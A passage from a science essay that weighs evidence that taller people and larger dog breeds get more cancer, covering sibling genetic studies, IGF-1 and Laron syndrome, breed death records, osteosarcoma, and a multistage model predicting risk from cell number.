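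The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. An increase of 18% per standard deviation compounds to about 29% per 10 cm, roughly twice the increase in the cohorts, with an interval from about 5% to 57%. Sibling comparisons are imprecise because siblings share many variants, so their scores differ less than those of unrelated people. In the same sample, the ordinary method gives about 14% per 10 cm, very close to the cohort result. In UK Biobank, each standard deviation of measured height raised the odds of cancer by 5%, whether or not the researchers compared people within families.

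The Norwegian data add little by themselves. HUNT participants reported their own cancers in questionnaires, so people who died of cancer before they could answer are missing. Only 6% of the Norwegian siblings had had cancer, compared with about 17% of the British ones, so UK Biobank supplied three-quarters of the cases. Ong and colleagues used the same UK Biobank volunteers, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

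Greater height also reduced the odds of coronary heart disease by 14% (3% to 23%). Better health or care in childhood would be expected to reduce the taller siblings' risk of heart disease, but it would probably reduce their risk of cancer too, so it is hard to see how it could explain height's opposite effects on the two diseases. Taller people may have healthier hearts for mechanical reasons, such as the wider arteries and better lung function that *Effects of childhood and adult height on later life cardiovascular disease risk* lists among the possible causes.

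Someone who dies young of heart disease cannot get cancer later, so taller people might have more cancer partly because more of them survive to an age when it is common. Howe and colleagues counted both fatal and non-fatal cases of each disease, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also needed at least two siblings from each family to be alive and willing to take part, and such families may be unusual.

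In an extra analysis of UK Biobank, Howe and colleagues grouped seven cancers whose risk hardly rises with height, including those of the lung, stomach, pancreas and bladder. The cohort researchers suspected that childhood poverty hides the effect of height on such cancers. If so, comparing siblings should uncover it, because they grow up in the same household. The odds ratio for measured height was 0.99 in the ordinary comparison and 1.01 among siblings. This counts against poverty hiding a large effect, although the sibling interval (0.88 to 1.15) still allows a moderate one.

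A sibling comparison cannot control for genes that affect both height and cancer risk, but in separate ways. If one sister inherits by chance a variant that strengthens growth signals, she may be taller than her sister and also have cells that divide more readily.

### People who lack IGF-1

People with Laron syndrome, a rare disorder, inherit a faulty receptor for growth hormone from both parents. Their bodies make the hormone but cannot respond to it, so they produce very little IGF-1, one of the main growth signals. Werner, Lapkina-Gendler and colleagues report in *Genome-Wide Profiling of Laron Syndrome Patients Identifies Novel Cancer Protection Pathways* that they are 4 to 10 standard deviations shorter than the median. For an adult, that is very roughly 25 to 65 cm shorter.

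Steuerman (2011), in *Congenital IGF1 deficiency tends to confer protection against post-natal development of malignancies*, gathered records of 538 people around the world who were born with too little IGF-1. None of the 230 with Laron syndrome had developed cancer. The other 308 lacked growth hormone for various genetic reasons, and seven of them had developed cancer. One of those seven also had xeroderma pigmentosum, an inherited failure of DNA repair that causes skin cancer by itself.

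A team working in Ecuador reached a similar result in the same year. They followed people with mutations in the growth hormone receptor for 22 years and asked families about others who had died earlier. They found one cancer, which was not fatal, while 17% of the control subjects had had cancer. Families' memories of a relative's final illness are less reliable than a cancer register, but such mistakes seem unlikely to explain so large a difference.

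Steuerman compared the patients with their relatives and found 30 confirmed cancers among 752 parents, siblings and children (4%), and 31 among 131 more distant relatives (24%). More distant relatives have no obvious biological reason to get six times as much cancer. They may have been older, or families may have been more likely to mention an uncle or grandmother who had cancer than one who did not. An earlier survey, *Patients with congenital deficiency of IGF-I seem protected* (2006), gives a range of 9–24% for relatives, which also shows how much the comparison depends on which relatives are included.

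Siblings are the best controls because they are closest in age to the patients with Laron syndrome. *Laron Syndrome Research Paves the Way for New Insights in Oncological Investigation* (Werner, Sarfstein and colleagues, 2020) reports that 5.8% of the patients' siblings had had cancer. At that rate, about 13 of the 230 patients should have had it, and the chance of finding none would be about one in a million. But cancer is so rare in young people that this chance depends heavily on the patients' ages. If they were so young that only 1% would be expected to have had cancer, the chance of finding none would be about 10%.

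The survey also reached only an estimated 30–40% of patients worldwide (Werner and Laron, 2023, *Insulin-like growth factors and aging*). Some of the others may have had cancer, or may have died before a specialist recognised the syndrome.

People who lack growth hormone can still develop tumours. *Occurrence of neoplasms in individuals with congenital, severe GH deficiency* (2018) describes five adults with tumours from an extended family in Brazil whose members inherit a different defect that leaves them with very little growth hormone. At least one of the tumours was a harmless skin growth, so these cases are only weak evidence against protection from cancer. Together with the seven in Steuerman's survey, though, they suggest that it is more accurate to call people with these conditions protected from cancer than immune to it.

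Even with these weaknesses, the scarcity of cancer in Laron syndrome is probably real, and it seems too great for short stature alone to explain. If risk changed by 14% per 10 cm at all heights, people who were 25 to 65 cm shorter would have 28–57% less cancer. The expected number of cases among the 230 patients would then fall from 13 to about 6 to 10. The relationship may not hold at such extreme heights, and the patients' ages also matter. But the gap between expected and observed cases suggests that IGF-1 affects cancer more than its usual association with height would predict.

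### Does IGF-1 explain the effect of height?

High IGF-1 levels are also associated with cancer in people without growth disorders. *Intermittent and Periodic Fasting, Hormones, and Cancer Prevention* mentions higher rates of colorectal, prostate and breast cancer. IGF-1 makes cells divide and helps damaged cells survive, so a causal effect is plausible. Werner and colleagues note in their 2020 review that it is less clear whether the hormone starts tumours or only speeds up existing ones.

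Higher IGF-1 within the normal range could raise cancer risk without explaining why tall people get more cancer, because tall adults have only slightly more of the hormone than short adults. In UK Biobank, the correlation between height and IGF-1 in the blood was 0.12 in men and 0.11 in women. People one standard deviation taller than average therefore have IGF-1 about 0.12 standard deviations above average. For this to account for 5% higher odds of cancer, each standard deviation of IGF-1 would have to raise the odds by about 50%, a remarkably strong effect for a hormone level within the normal range.

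Howe and colleagues tested whether height variants raise IGF-1 as well as cancer risk. In the ordinary analysis of UK Biobank siblings, each additional standard deviation of genetically predicted height changed IGF-1 by −0.005 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The within-family comparison showed a small decrease (−0.045) that could be due to chance. So the variants seem to raise cancer risk without raising IGF-1 in adult blood.

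Another team studied 414,923 UK Biobank volunteers, 22,647 of whom developed cancer over about six years. They tested whether an extra 10 cm of height raised cancer risk by a larger percentage in people with high IGF-1 than in people with low IGF-1, and found no strong evidence of this interaction in either sex.

This result suggests that height can affect cancer risk without high adult IGF-1, but it does not show that IGF-1 is harmless. If IGF-1 doubled everyone's cancer risk and height added 10% to it, tall people would have 10% more cancer at every level of IGF-1, and there would be no interaction even though the hormone was a powerful cause. The published UK Biobank ratios also look oddly low, at 1.008 per 5 cm in men and 1.010 in women, while Choi and colleagues found 1.09 per 5 cm in Korea. The UK Biobank figures would fit the other studies much better if they were really per 1 cm.

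All of these tests used IGF-1 levels in middle-aged and older adults. But the hormone affects height mainly in childhood and adolescence, and one blood test at 56 is a poor guide to a person's level at 13. High levels during growth could affect tissues long after the levels have fallen. To test this directly, researchers would need to take blood samples from many thousands of children and follow them for decades.

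Other evidence is mixed. Howe and colleagues found that leg length and trunk length had similar associations with cancer, although most of the organs where common cancers start are in the trunk. That fits a general effect of growth at least as well as an effect of larger organs, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish between the two. A genetic study of breast cancer found that height raised the risk only of tumours with hormone receptors, which let tumours respond to oestrogen or progesterone. If extra breast cells fully explained the link, height should probably raise the risk of other breast tumours too.

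The genetic studies and the sibling comparison make it likely that height, or something inseparable from it, causes cancer. They cannot easily separate the effect of extra cells from that of growth signals, because a child who grows more also makes more cells. In the multistage model, stronger growth signals could raise both C, the number of cells at risk, and k, how often those cells divide. A genetic variant that raises both will appear in these studies only as a variant for height. One approach is to calculate how much extra cancer the additional cells alone should cause, and check whether tall people have more than that.

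## What the death records of dog breeds show

Dog breeds differ in size far more than people do. A 77 kg mastiff weighs more than 35 times as much as a 2.1 kg Chihuahua. Three collections of death records, from the United States, Britain and Finland, cover more than 130,000 dogs. In all three, the share of deaths from cancer rises with weight up to about 30–40 kg and is somewhat lower in the very largest breeds.

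### Three collections of death records

The American figures come from *Mortality in North American dogs from 1984 to 2004* (Fleming, Creevy and Promislow, 2011), which covers 74,556 dogs whose visits to a veterinary hospital ended in death. Whole Dog Journal's *A Study of Breed-Related Causes of Death in Dogs* adds that the records came from 27 teaching hospitals and that 82 breeds had the minimum of 100 dogs needed for comparison. The causes of death come from medical records, which are more reliable than owners' recollections. But teaching hospitals see more severe and unusual cases than ordinary vets do, so cancers that need specialist treatment are probably overrepresented. Fleming and colleagues also used the standard weight for each breed, not the weight of each dog.

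The British figures come from a survey of dog owners, described in *Methods and mortality results of a health survey of purebred dogs* (Adams, Evans and colleagues, 2010). The researchers sent about 58,000 questionnaires to members of breed clubs and asked about every dog that had died in the previous ten years. Owners returned 24% of the forms and reported 15,881 deaths, of which 27% were from cancer, 18% from "old age" and 11% from heart conditions. The response rate ranged from 4.5% to 64.7% between breeds. Owners who had lost a dog to cancer may have been keener to reply, and Adams and colleagues accept that many of the breeds may not represent British pedigree dogs in general. Some samples were also very small. Owners reported only 28 deaths of Brittanys, so one more cancer death would have raised cancer's share of deaths in that breed by almost four percentage points.

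In Finland, owners can enter a dog's death in the Kennel Club's public database at any time. In *How Size and Genetic Diversity Shape Lifespan Across Breeds*, Kraus describes a study of more than 40,000 of these dogs, from 118 breeds, that excluded accidental deaths. Because the database is large and permanent, it is probably more representative than a single survey, but owners again reported the cause of death.

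Kraus and her colleagues also corrected a bias in the recorded lifespans. A dog born in 2012 whose death was in the database by January 2020 cannot have lived much beyond seven. Its littermates that were still alive are missing from the data, so the average lifespan looks too short. The researchers therefore used only dogs born between 1988 and 2002, almost all of which had died, to calculate lifespans. The correction added up to three years to a breed's average, with the largest increases for small breeds and those that had become more popular. The same bias can lower the cancer share of a recently popular breed, because its dogs are mostly young, and young dogs seldom die of cancer.

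### How the cancer share changes with weight

Almost a third of the adult dogs in the American records died of cancer, and it was the leading cause of death in all but 11 breeds. Cancer killed 4% of miniature pinschers, 7.5% of Chihuahuas, 7.9% of Pomeranians and 9.2% of Maltese, compared with 47% of Bouviers des Flandres, a large herding breed, and 55% of Bernese mountain dogs.

In *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality in breeds*, Nunney (2024) combined the three collections, which gave him 85 breeds with figures from at least two countries. Chihuahuas, Pomeranians and Pekingese had the lowest shares of deaths from cancer, at 10% or less. Six of the nine breeds with the highest shares, including the top three, weighed between 29 and 42 kg. The three breeds that weighed more than 60 kg had lower shares.

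For the 36 breeds in all three collections, the correlation was 0.74 between the American and British figures, 0.74 between the British and Finnish, and 0.59 between the American and Finnish. This means that one country's figures account for about 35–55% of the variation between breeds in another. That is good agreement for such different sources, so the pattern is unlikely to be a product of the peculiarities of teaching hospitals or breed clubs. The agreement doesn't rule out errors common to all three countries, such as a tendency to look harder for cancer in large dogs.

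*A scan for genes associated with cancer mortality and longevity* (Doherty, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) used cancer figures for 72,376 dogs, but these were Fleming's dogs, so the figures are not independent evidence. Among the 63 breeds with genetic data, cancer's share of deaths correlated with weight (0.50) but hardly at all with life expectancy (−0.06). Heavier breeds had shorter lives (−0.68). After Doherty and colleagues removed the effect of weight, longer-lived breeds had a slightly higher share of deaths from cancer (0.24). So a long life seems to raise the cancer share, as the multistage model predicts, but the raw correlation doesn't show this because the longest-lived breeds are also the smallest.

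### What a share of deaths can hide

The share of a breed's deaths attributed to cancer depends on which deaths researchers count. *Lifespan of companion dogs seen in three independent primary care veterinary clinics* covers 1,529 deaths at American clinics, of which 364 were from cancer. That is 46% of the 800 deaths with a known disease type, but only 24% of all the deaths. The Finnish shares also leave out dogs without a diagnosed cause of death, according to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*. Shares for one breed can therefore differ greatly between studies. *Life expectancy and causes of death in Bernese mountain dogs in Switzerland* attributes 222 of 287 classified deaths to cancer, or 77%, compared with 55% for the breed in the American records. Swiss Bernese mountain dogs may get more cancer, but the difference could also come from how researchers counted deaths.

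"Old age" causes a similar problem. It isn't a disease, and some dogs whose owners gave it as the cause of death must have had cancers that nobody looked for. Kraus reports that "old age" was a more common cause of death in small breeds. If vets examine a frail 15-year-old terrier less thoroughly than a sick 8-year-old retriever, the records will undercount cancer in small dogs.

Small dogs are also more prone to some other diseases that can kill them before cancer does. Nam, White and colleagues (2024) found in *Dog size and patterns of disease history across the canine age spectrum* that owners reported heart disease in 11% of dogs under 10 kg and 2% of those 40 kg or more. Deaths from heart disease lower the share of small-breed deaths caused by cancer, which exaggerates the difference in cancer risk between small and large breeds.

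Among the largest breeds, early death has the opposite effect and hides some of the cancer risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both a medium breed and a giant breed, cancer kills 10 of every 100 dogs before age 10 and 30% of those that reach it. In the medium breed, another 20 dogs die early of other causes. Cancer later kills 21 of the remaining 70, for a total of 31%. In the giant breed, 60 die early of other causes, and cancer later kills 9 of the remaining 30, for a total of 19%. The giant breed has a lower share of deaths from cancer, although its dogs face the same cancer risk both before and after age 10.

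Many giant dogs die before the age at which new cancers are most common in dogs. *Giant dog breeds under primary veterinary care in the UK* reports a median age at death of 8.9 years, and three-quarters of the dogs had died before they were 11. *Incidence rates of the most common canine tumors*, which uses Switzerland's cancer registry, shows that the rate of new malignant tumours peaks at age 11, at 869 per 100,000 dogs a year, compared with 338 for dogs of all ages.

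Owners also influence when a dog dies and what cause is recorded. Vets put down 88% of the giant dogs for which the British records give the manner of death. Kraus points out that a large dog in poor health is harder to look after than a small one, so its owner may choose euthanasia sooner. A Great Dane that can no longer stand may be put down because of joint problems a year before a tumour would have appeared.

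Even if the shares were accurate, they would be a poor guide to particular cancers. *Breed-Predispositions to Cancer in Pedigree Dogs* (Dobson, 2013) suggests that breeds with a share above 30% in the British survey might have a high risk of cancer, and those below 25% a low one. Yet Belgian shepherds, one of its examples of the low group, are unusually prone to stomach cancer. The cut-offs are also too close together for small samples. In a breed with 100 recorded deaths and a true share of 27%, the recorded share could fall anywhere from about 18% to 36% by chance.

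### Comparing dogs of the same age

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing dogs of the same age. The Dog Aging Project, a long-term study of American pet dogs, asks owners whether a vet has ever diagnosed their dog with various diseases. Nam and colleagues used the owners' answers for 27,541 dogs, about half of them purebred. Owners reported a history of cancer or another tumour in 1,751 dogs, or 6%. The proportion was 4% in dogs under 10 kg, 6% at 10–20 kg, 7% at 20–30 kg, 8% at 30–40 kg and 7% over 40 kg.

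This pattern resembles the one in the death records, including the dip among the heaviest dogs. But when Nam and colleagues adjusted for age, each additional 13 kg of body weight multiplied the proportion of dogs with a history of cancer by 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 1.45). At that rate, a 36 kg dog is about twice as likely to have had cancer as a 10 kg dog of the same age. The effect of weight was slightly stronger in older dogs. Adjusting for sex, region and whether the dog was purebred made almost no difference.

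The survey therefore confirms that cancer rises with size, using a method that does not depend on what else dogs die of. It is less informative about giant dogs, because the calculation assumes that every extra 13 kg has the same proportional effect. It also included only living dogs, so it missed those that had died soon after diagnosis. If large dogs die of cancer faster, the true effect of size is larger than 1.40. Owners volunteered to take part, and the question covered all tumours, including harmless ones.

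A smaller study, *Morbidity and mortality in elderly dogs*, covers only old dogs, which excludes deaths in youth. Cancer killed 45 of the 81 dogs that weighed more than 20 kg (56%) and 42 of the 109 lighter ones (39%).

Large dogs also die of cancer younger. In the Finnish data, the average age at death from cancer ranged from 6.7 to 13.0 years across breeds, and it fell as weight rose. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a breed that rarely lives past 10 cannot have many cancer deaths at 13. *Age at Tumor Diagnosis in 14,636 Canine Cases*, from an Italian registry, has the same difficulty, since it includes only dogs with tumours. It does show that age at diagnosis depends on more than size. Flat-faced and long-nosed dogs were diagnosed younger than dogs with medium-length heads, even after the researchers allowed for size, sex and neutering.

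Kraus thinks that large dogs get cancer early partly because they age faster. Each extra kilogram shortened a breed's expected lifespan by 26 days, and large dogs died younger even when their owners gave old age as the cause. If that is right, a nine-year-old Great Dane is biologically older than a nine-year-old terrier, and comparing them at the same age in years does not isolate the effect of size. Some of the 40% increase per 13 kg would then be due to faster ageing rather than extra cells.

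### Bone cancer

In dogs, the risk of osteosarcoma, a cancer that usually begins in bone, rises with body size far more steeply than the risk of other cancers. It is painful, and by diagnosis about 90% of affected dogs already have at least microscopic tumours elsewhere, usually in the lungs.

O'Neill, Edmunds and colleagues searched the 2016 records of 905,552 dogs at 887 ordinary British veterinary clinics and confirmed 331 cases of osteosarcoma (*Dog breeds and conformations predisposed to osteosarcoma in the UK*, 2023). Their counts give the following rates for dogs with a recorded adult weight.

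| Adult weight | Dogs with osteosarcoma | Cases per 10,000 dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10–20 kg | 24 | 1.4 |
| 20–30 kg | 64 | 5.4 |
| 30–40 kg | 78 | 11 |
| 40–50 kg | 48 | 24 |
| 50–60 kg | 25 | 56 |
| 60 kg or more | 8 | 42 |

Dogs of 50–60 kg had about 300 times the osteosarcoma rate of dogs under 10 kg, although they weighed perhaps eight times as much. The exact multiple is uncertain because the rates are not adjusted for age and the lowest rate is based on four dogs. In the Dog Aging Project, by comparison, a history of any cancer was only about twice as common in dogs of 30–40 kg as in the smallest dogs.

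*Dog breeds and body conformations with predisposition to osteosarcoma in the UK* (Edmunds, Smalley and colleagues, 2021) had far more cases. It compared 1,756 dogs in which a pathology laboratory had identified osteosarcoma to 905,211 dogs without it. The odds of osteosarcoma were 45 times as high (34 to 61) in dogs over 40 kg as in those under 10 kg. The two studies are not fully independent because they took their healthy dogs from the same clinic database, but their cases came from different sources.

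Weight alone does not determine a dog's risk. Greyhounds weigh about as much as Labradors, but O'Neill and colleagues found that the odds of osteosarcoma were 12 times as high in greyhounds as in crossbred dogs, and 1.6 times as high in Labradors. The odds were 27 times as high in Rottweilers and 118 times as high in Scottish deerhounds, though the deerhound figure comes from four cases and could be anywhere from 41 to 341. According to Nunney, osteosarcoma causes about 15–20% of deerhound deaths, and inherited differences account for about 69% of the variation in risk within the breed.

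#### Does growth cause it?

The location of osteosarcomas suggests that bone growth affects the risk. In large dogs, about 95% of these tumours are in the limbs or pelvis, usually near the ends of the long bones, close to the growth plates where a young dog's bones lengthen. In small dogs, osteosarcoma is rarer, and more than 65% of cases are in the skull, spine or ribs. Large breeds take longer to finish growing, and Nunney mentions a suggestion that this extended growth itself damages the bone.

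Shorter legs also seem to go with lower risk. Breeds with inherited short legs, such as dachshunds, had about one-tenth of the odds of other breeds in O'Neill's study and about one-eighth in Edmunds's. But most short-legged breeds are also small, and O'Neill and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for each dog's weight, so it partly repeats the evidence about size. Their comparison within breeds is more useful. Dogs at or above the average weight for their breed had 1.65 times the odds of lighter dogs of the same breed (1.27 to 2.13), which differences between breeds cannot explain. This result could still reflect either growth or load, because a heavier dog also puts more stress on its legs.

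Genetic studies provide a possible mechanism. Edmunds and colleagues describe scans of Irish wolfhounds, Rottweilers and greyhounds that linked osteosarcoma to variants near the gene for IGF-1. Doherty and colleagues found that variants in the same gene help explain weight differences between breeds. Breeders who chose the largest puppies may therefore have selected for a growth signal that also promotes bone cancer. Alternatively, the harmful variants may lie next to the size variants on the chromosome, so dogs usually inherit them together. The five breeds that one review ranked as most at risk belong to four separate branches of the dog family tree, so their risk is unlikely to come from a single shared ancestor.

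The age at diagnosis is harder to explain by growth. Half of the dogs in O'Neill's study were at least 9.6 years old at diagnosis, long after their bones had stopped growing, and only eight were under four. A small early peak in cases, at about two years of age, may reflect inherited variants. If growth is responsible, it must leave mutant cells or damaged bone that become dangerous only years later. Years of carrying a heavy body would explain the late cases more simply.

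#### Tall adolescents

Osteosarcoma is much rarer in people, with about three cases per million a year, compared with about 340 per million dogs in the British clinics. Human cases also peak at two ages, but the early peak, at 15–19 years, is far more important than the early peak in dogs. It comes during or just after the teenage growth spurt. Edmunds and colleagues list high birth weight, early growth at puberty and above-average height as risk factors.

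In one study of osteosarcoma, adolescents taller than the median made up 62% of cases, so the taller half had about 1.6 times the risk of the shorter half (62 divided by 38). The two halves of a population differ in average height by roughly 10 cm, which suggests that risk rises by about 60% per 10 cm, compared with 14–16% for all cancers in the cohort studies of adults. This is a rough calculation, and it may partly reflect the timing of growth, because teenagers who reach puberty early are temporarily tall for their age. But in both people and dogs, osteosarcoma seems to depend on size much more strongly than most cancers do.

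Osteosarcoma is a poor test of whether extra cells cause cancer, because its risk rises too steeply with body size. In the multistage model, dogs that weigh eight times as much should have roughly eight times the cancer risk, not 45 or 300 times. Something else must also change as dogs get larger, which could be growth signals, load on the bones or particular inherited variants.

Osteosarcoma is too rare to explain the overall link between size and cancer in dogs. In *Longevity and mortality in Kennel Club registered dog breeds in the UK*, a survey of 5,663 deaths in 2014, bone tumours caused only 3.4% of deaths. They add a great deal to the share of deaths caused by cancer in deerhounds and some other giant breeds, but very little in 15 kg dogs, and that share is already rising with body size at 15 kg.

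### Mammary tumours and unusual breeds

Mammary tumours do not follow the general trend. Nunney cites a Swiss registry study that found them more often in small breeds than in large ones. In women, by contrast, breast cancer becomes more common with height. Small dogs live longer, which gives tumours more time to appear, but that should raise their rates of other cancers too. Spaying may matter more, because spaying a dog young is thought to lower its risk of mammary tumours. If owners of large dogs have them spayed more often or earlier, the difference between breeds would have little to do with size.

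Some breeds also have much more cancer than others of similar weight. Nunney compared each breed's share of deaths from cancer with the share that a fitted curve predicted from its size. Flat-coated retrievers, Bernese mountain dogs, bullmastiffs and Scottish terriers were all more than 50% above the prediction. Among 85 breeds, about two should be that far outside the normal range by chance, so four is not remarkable. The stronger evidence is that flat-coated retrievers stood out in both Britain and Finland, and Bernese mountain dogs in both Finland and the United States.

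Scottish terriers have about 20 times the bladder cancer risk of mixed-breed dogs, which shows how a single cancer can raise a small breed's total. In all ten terrier breeds with figures from at least two collections, the share of deaths from cancer was higher than expected. The average excess was 55%, or about 8 more cancer deaths per 100 dogs. A result this consistent would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. The cause may be the breeds' shared ancestry.

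Doherty and colleagues looked for genetic variants that might explain such differences. After adjusting for weight and life expectancy, they tested 1,544 variants in or near genes with known roles in cancer and found three with a clear association. But they did not know which of their 1,274 dogs had died of cancer, so they gave each dog its breed's average for cancer deaths. This meant they were in effect comparing 63 breeds, and the three variants still need testing in individual dogs.

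Nunney found no general link between inbreeding and cancer, but one popular male can spread a harmful genetic variant through a breed. Whole Dog Journal mentions a suggestion that this happened in golden retrievers through a dog that fathered more than 1,000 puppies and later died of haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels.

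## Does the number of cells explain the pattern in people and dogs?

If tall people and large dogs get more cancer because they have more cells, the multistage model should predict how much more. Leonard Nunney used the model to calculate this for both. His prediction for people is close to what the cohort studies found, and his curve for dog breeds reproduces both the rise in cancer with weight and the lower share in giant breeds. The result for people is more convincing because he could not adjust the prediction to fit the cancer data. But in both species, stronger growth signals could produce a similar pattern.

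### The predicted effect of height

Suppose that a tall person and a short person of the same age differ only in C, their number of cells at risk. In the basic formula, p ≈ C(ukT)^M, the ratio of their risks equals the ratio of their cell numbers, because u, k, T and M cancel. The rate of new cancers is also proportional to C, so the hazard ratio, which cohort studies report, is the same.

Nobody has counted the cells, so Nunney (2018), in *Size matters*, estimated their number from height. He assumed that the number of cells is proportional to height raised to a power, b. Measurements of lean body mass (everything except fat) give a b of 2.05 for women and 1.86 for men. If tall people had the same proportions as short people, b would be 3, because volume increases with the cube of length, but tall people are slimmer for their height. Total weight would be a worse guide than lean mass because,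 as Nunney pointed out in 2013, the fat that adults gain generally comes from larger cells, not more of them.

For two people who are 5 cm above and 5 cm below the average height, h, the prediction is

hazard ratio per 10 cm = ((h + 5) / (h − 5))^b

For women with an average height of 162 cm, this is 167/157, or 1.064, raised to the power 2.05. The table shows the results for both sexes.

| | Women | Men |
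|---|---|---|
| Average height | 162 cm | 175 cm |
| b | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Calculation | (167/157)^2.05 | (180/170)^1.86 |
| Predicted ratio per 10 cm | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Observed, average of the cohorts Nunney pooled | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Observed by Choi and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.10 |

Nunney's observed figures come from four large cohorts of women and three of men, in Britain, the United States, Korea, and a group of three European countries. The figures are all adjusted for age, body-mass index and smoking. The agreement between the predicted and observed figures is impressive because the prediction uses no cancer data.

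It is less exact in other data. Two of the four cohorts had higher ratios for women than his average of 1.12. The British ratio was 1.16, and *Pooled cohort study on height and risk of cancer and cancer death*, which covers Austria, Norway and Sweden, reports 1.07 per 5 cm, or about 1.14 per 10 cm. The American cohort may have lowered the average, since breast cancer risk rose by only 9% per 10 cm there, compared with 17–39% in the other three.

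The largest discrepancy is in the later and much larger Korean study. The result for Korean men matches the prediction, but in Korean women cancer rose almost twice as steeply with height as predicted from their cell numbers. Their shorter stature explains little of this, because the predicted ratio for women who average 155 cm is still only 1.14. Something besides cell number must be raising the Korean women's ratio, though it could be a difference in diagnosis rather than biology.

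### Individual cancers

Organs scale differently with height. Brain weight is roughly proportional to height (b = 1), while spleen weight rises with the cube of height (b = 3). If most organs fall between these, the ratio for a particular cancer should be between 1.06 and about 1.20. Nunney examined 23 categories of cancer and found that risk clearly increased with height in 18 and clearly decreased in none. When he combined the sexes, only melanoma was clearly above the range. Thyroid cancer had a higher average than melanoma, at 1.26, but the separate estimates varied from 0.96 to 1.54.

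This range is easy to hit, because the extra risk at its top (20%) is more than three times that at its bottom (6%). A stricter test would use the value of b for the organ in which each cancer starts, and the prediction would probably fail for brain cancer. With b at 1, the ratio for the brain should be about 1.06, but Radkiewicz and colleagues found 1.19 in Sweden, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 1.24. The ratios for acute myeloid leukaemia (1.27) and kidney cancer (1.23) were higher than even the cube of height would predict, although both confidence intervals extend down to about 1.20. Cell number therefore predicts the average effect of height better than it predicts the effect on individual cancers.

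Breast cancer provides some more direct evidence that tissue size matters. Nunney cites studies in which women with larger breasts had a higher risk, especially when researchers had recorded breast size in young, relatively lean women, whose breasts contain less fat.

### Melanoma and faster cell division

Skin area increases with roughly the 1.5th power of height, so a person who is 10 cm taller should have about 9% more skin cells and a melanoma ratio of 1.09. The observed ratio was 1.24. The ratios for other skin cancers also exceeded the prediction, at 1.25 in women and 1.21 in men.

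Nunney suggests that taller people's skin cells also divide slightly more often. The formula then has a second factor:

hazard ratio = (ratio of cell numbers) × (ratio of division rates)^M

To raise the ratio from 1.09 to 1.24, the second factor must be 1.24/1.09, or about 1.14. The division rate must then be 3.3% higher per 10 cm of height if melanoma needs four driver mutations (1.033^4 is about 1.14), or 2.2% higher if it needs six.

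IGF-1 could cause the faster division. Nunney cites evidence that cells in the lining of the colon divide faster in people with more of the hormone, and that skin cells in a dish also divide faster with more of it. The averages and correlations in *Does insulin-like growth factor moderate the association between height and risk* imply that people who are 10 cm taller have 4–5% more IGF-1 in their blood. Cell division would have to increase by about half that percentage, which is plausible. However, the height variants that Howe and colleagues studied raised cancer risk without raising adult IGF-1, so the hormone cannot easily explain the genetic results.

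Colon cancer is a test of this explanation, because the lining of the colon renews itself constantly and its cancers probably need more mutations than melanoma does. With M at 6, a 2% higher division rate would multiply colon cancer risk by a further 1.13, for a total of about 1.27 in women and 1.25 in men. The Swedish ratios were 1.24 in women and 1.14 in men. The women's ratio fits faster division, but the men's is close to what cell number alone predicts.

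Sun exposure is another possible explanation. Radkiewicz and colleagues mention that taller people have more skin to expose, but the prediction of 1.09 already includes this. Sunlight could explain the rest only if each patch of a tall person's skin received more of it, for instance because taller people are wealthier and take more sunny holidays.

### What the model predicts for Laron syndrome

People with Laron syndrome, who produce very little IGF-1, allow a test at much more extreme heights. Nunney gives their average adult height as about 118 cm for women and 124 cm for men. Compared with people of average height, their predicted risk is

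- (118/162)^2.05 = 0.52 for women, and
- (124/175)^1.86 = 0.53 for men.

These patients have fewer cells than other people, so they should get about half as much cancer. At their siblings' rate, about 13 of the 230 patients in Steuerman's survey would have had cancer. Half that rate would give about 7 cases, but there were none. If the patients were as old as their siblings, the chance of finding no cases when 7 are expected is about one in a thousand.

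Slower cell division could explain the missing cases. If these patients' cells divided 30% less often (an invented figure) and cancer needed four mutations, their remaining risk would fall to 0.7^4, or 24%, of its value. The expected number of cases would then be less than two.

### Could growth signals explain the height effect by themselves?

The same arithmetic weakens the case for cell number in people of ordinary height. Suppose taller people had no more cells at risk than shorter people, but their cells divided 3% faster per 10 cm of height. With M at 4, the hazard ratio would be 1.03^4, or 1.13, which is what Nunney predicts for women from cell number.

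Nunney's prediction still has an advantage, because he derived it from body measurements, whereas the 3% was chosen to give the right answer. Tall people certainly have more cells, but nobody has measured whether their cells divide faster, or by how much. If both effects were that large in every tissue, the combined ratio for women would be about 1.28, which is too high for cancer as a whole. The observed ratios are therefore consistent with a modest general increase in cell division, or a larger one if fewer of the extra cells are at risk than Nunney assumes.

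Nunney tried to separate the explanations by looking at obesity. If lifelong exposure to insulin and IGF-1 caused the extra cancer in both tall and obese people, the cancers that rise most with height should also rise most with obesity. He found no such correlation in women (−0.02) and a weak one in men (0.33) that could be due to chance. But the comparison in men included only 16 types of cancer, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.7.

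Giovannucci (2019), in *A growing link*, doubts that IGF-1 and cell number are competing explanations. IGF-1 helps determine organ size, so it could cause cancer by giving people more cells. In that case, researchers who found an effect of childhood IGF-1 and those who found an effect of cell number would be describing the same process.

Giovannucci would rather measure organs than height, noting that many organs are about twice as large in a moderately large man as in a moderately small woman. Nunney compared the sexes using height alone. Men are about 13 cm taller, so if risk rises with the square of height (b = 2), they should have (175/162)^2, or 1.17, times women's risk. Men's actual excess risk, leaving out cancers of the breast and reproductive organs, is about 35–55%, so Nunney concludes that cell number explains only about a third of it. However, his calculation assumes that a man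 and a woman of the same height have equally large organs. If men's organs are larger at the same height, cell number may explain more of the excess.

### A curve for dog breeds

Dogs vary far more in size than people, but large breeds also die younger, so a prediction for them has to include lifespan. In his 2024 study, Nunney assumed that the number of cells at risk is proportional to a breed's weight. The formula becomes

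p = A × W × T^M

where p is the cancer share of deaths, W is the breed's weight in kilograms, T is its expected lifespan in years, and A is a constant that covers cell division, mutation rates and the number of cells per kilogram.

He estimated lifespan (T) from weight (W) as T = 13.3 − 0.08W, using British and American records. He didn't use each breed's actual lifespan because cancer itself shortens it. A breed with a lot of cancer would have a low T, so the cancer-risk formula would predict little cancer for it.

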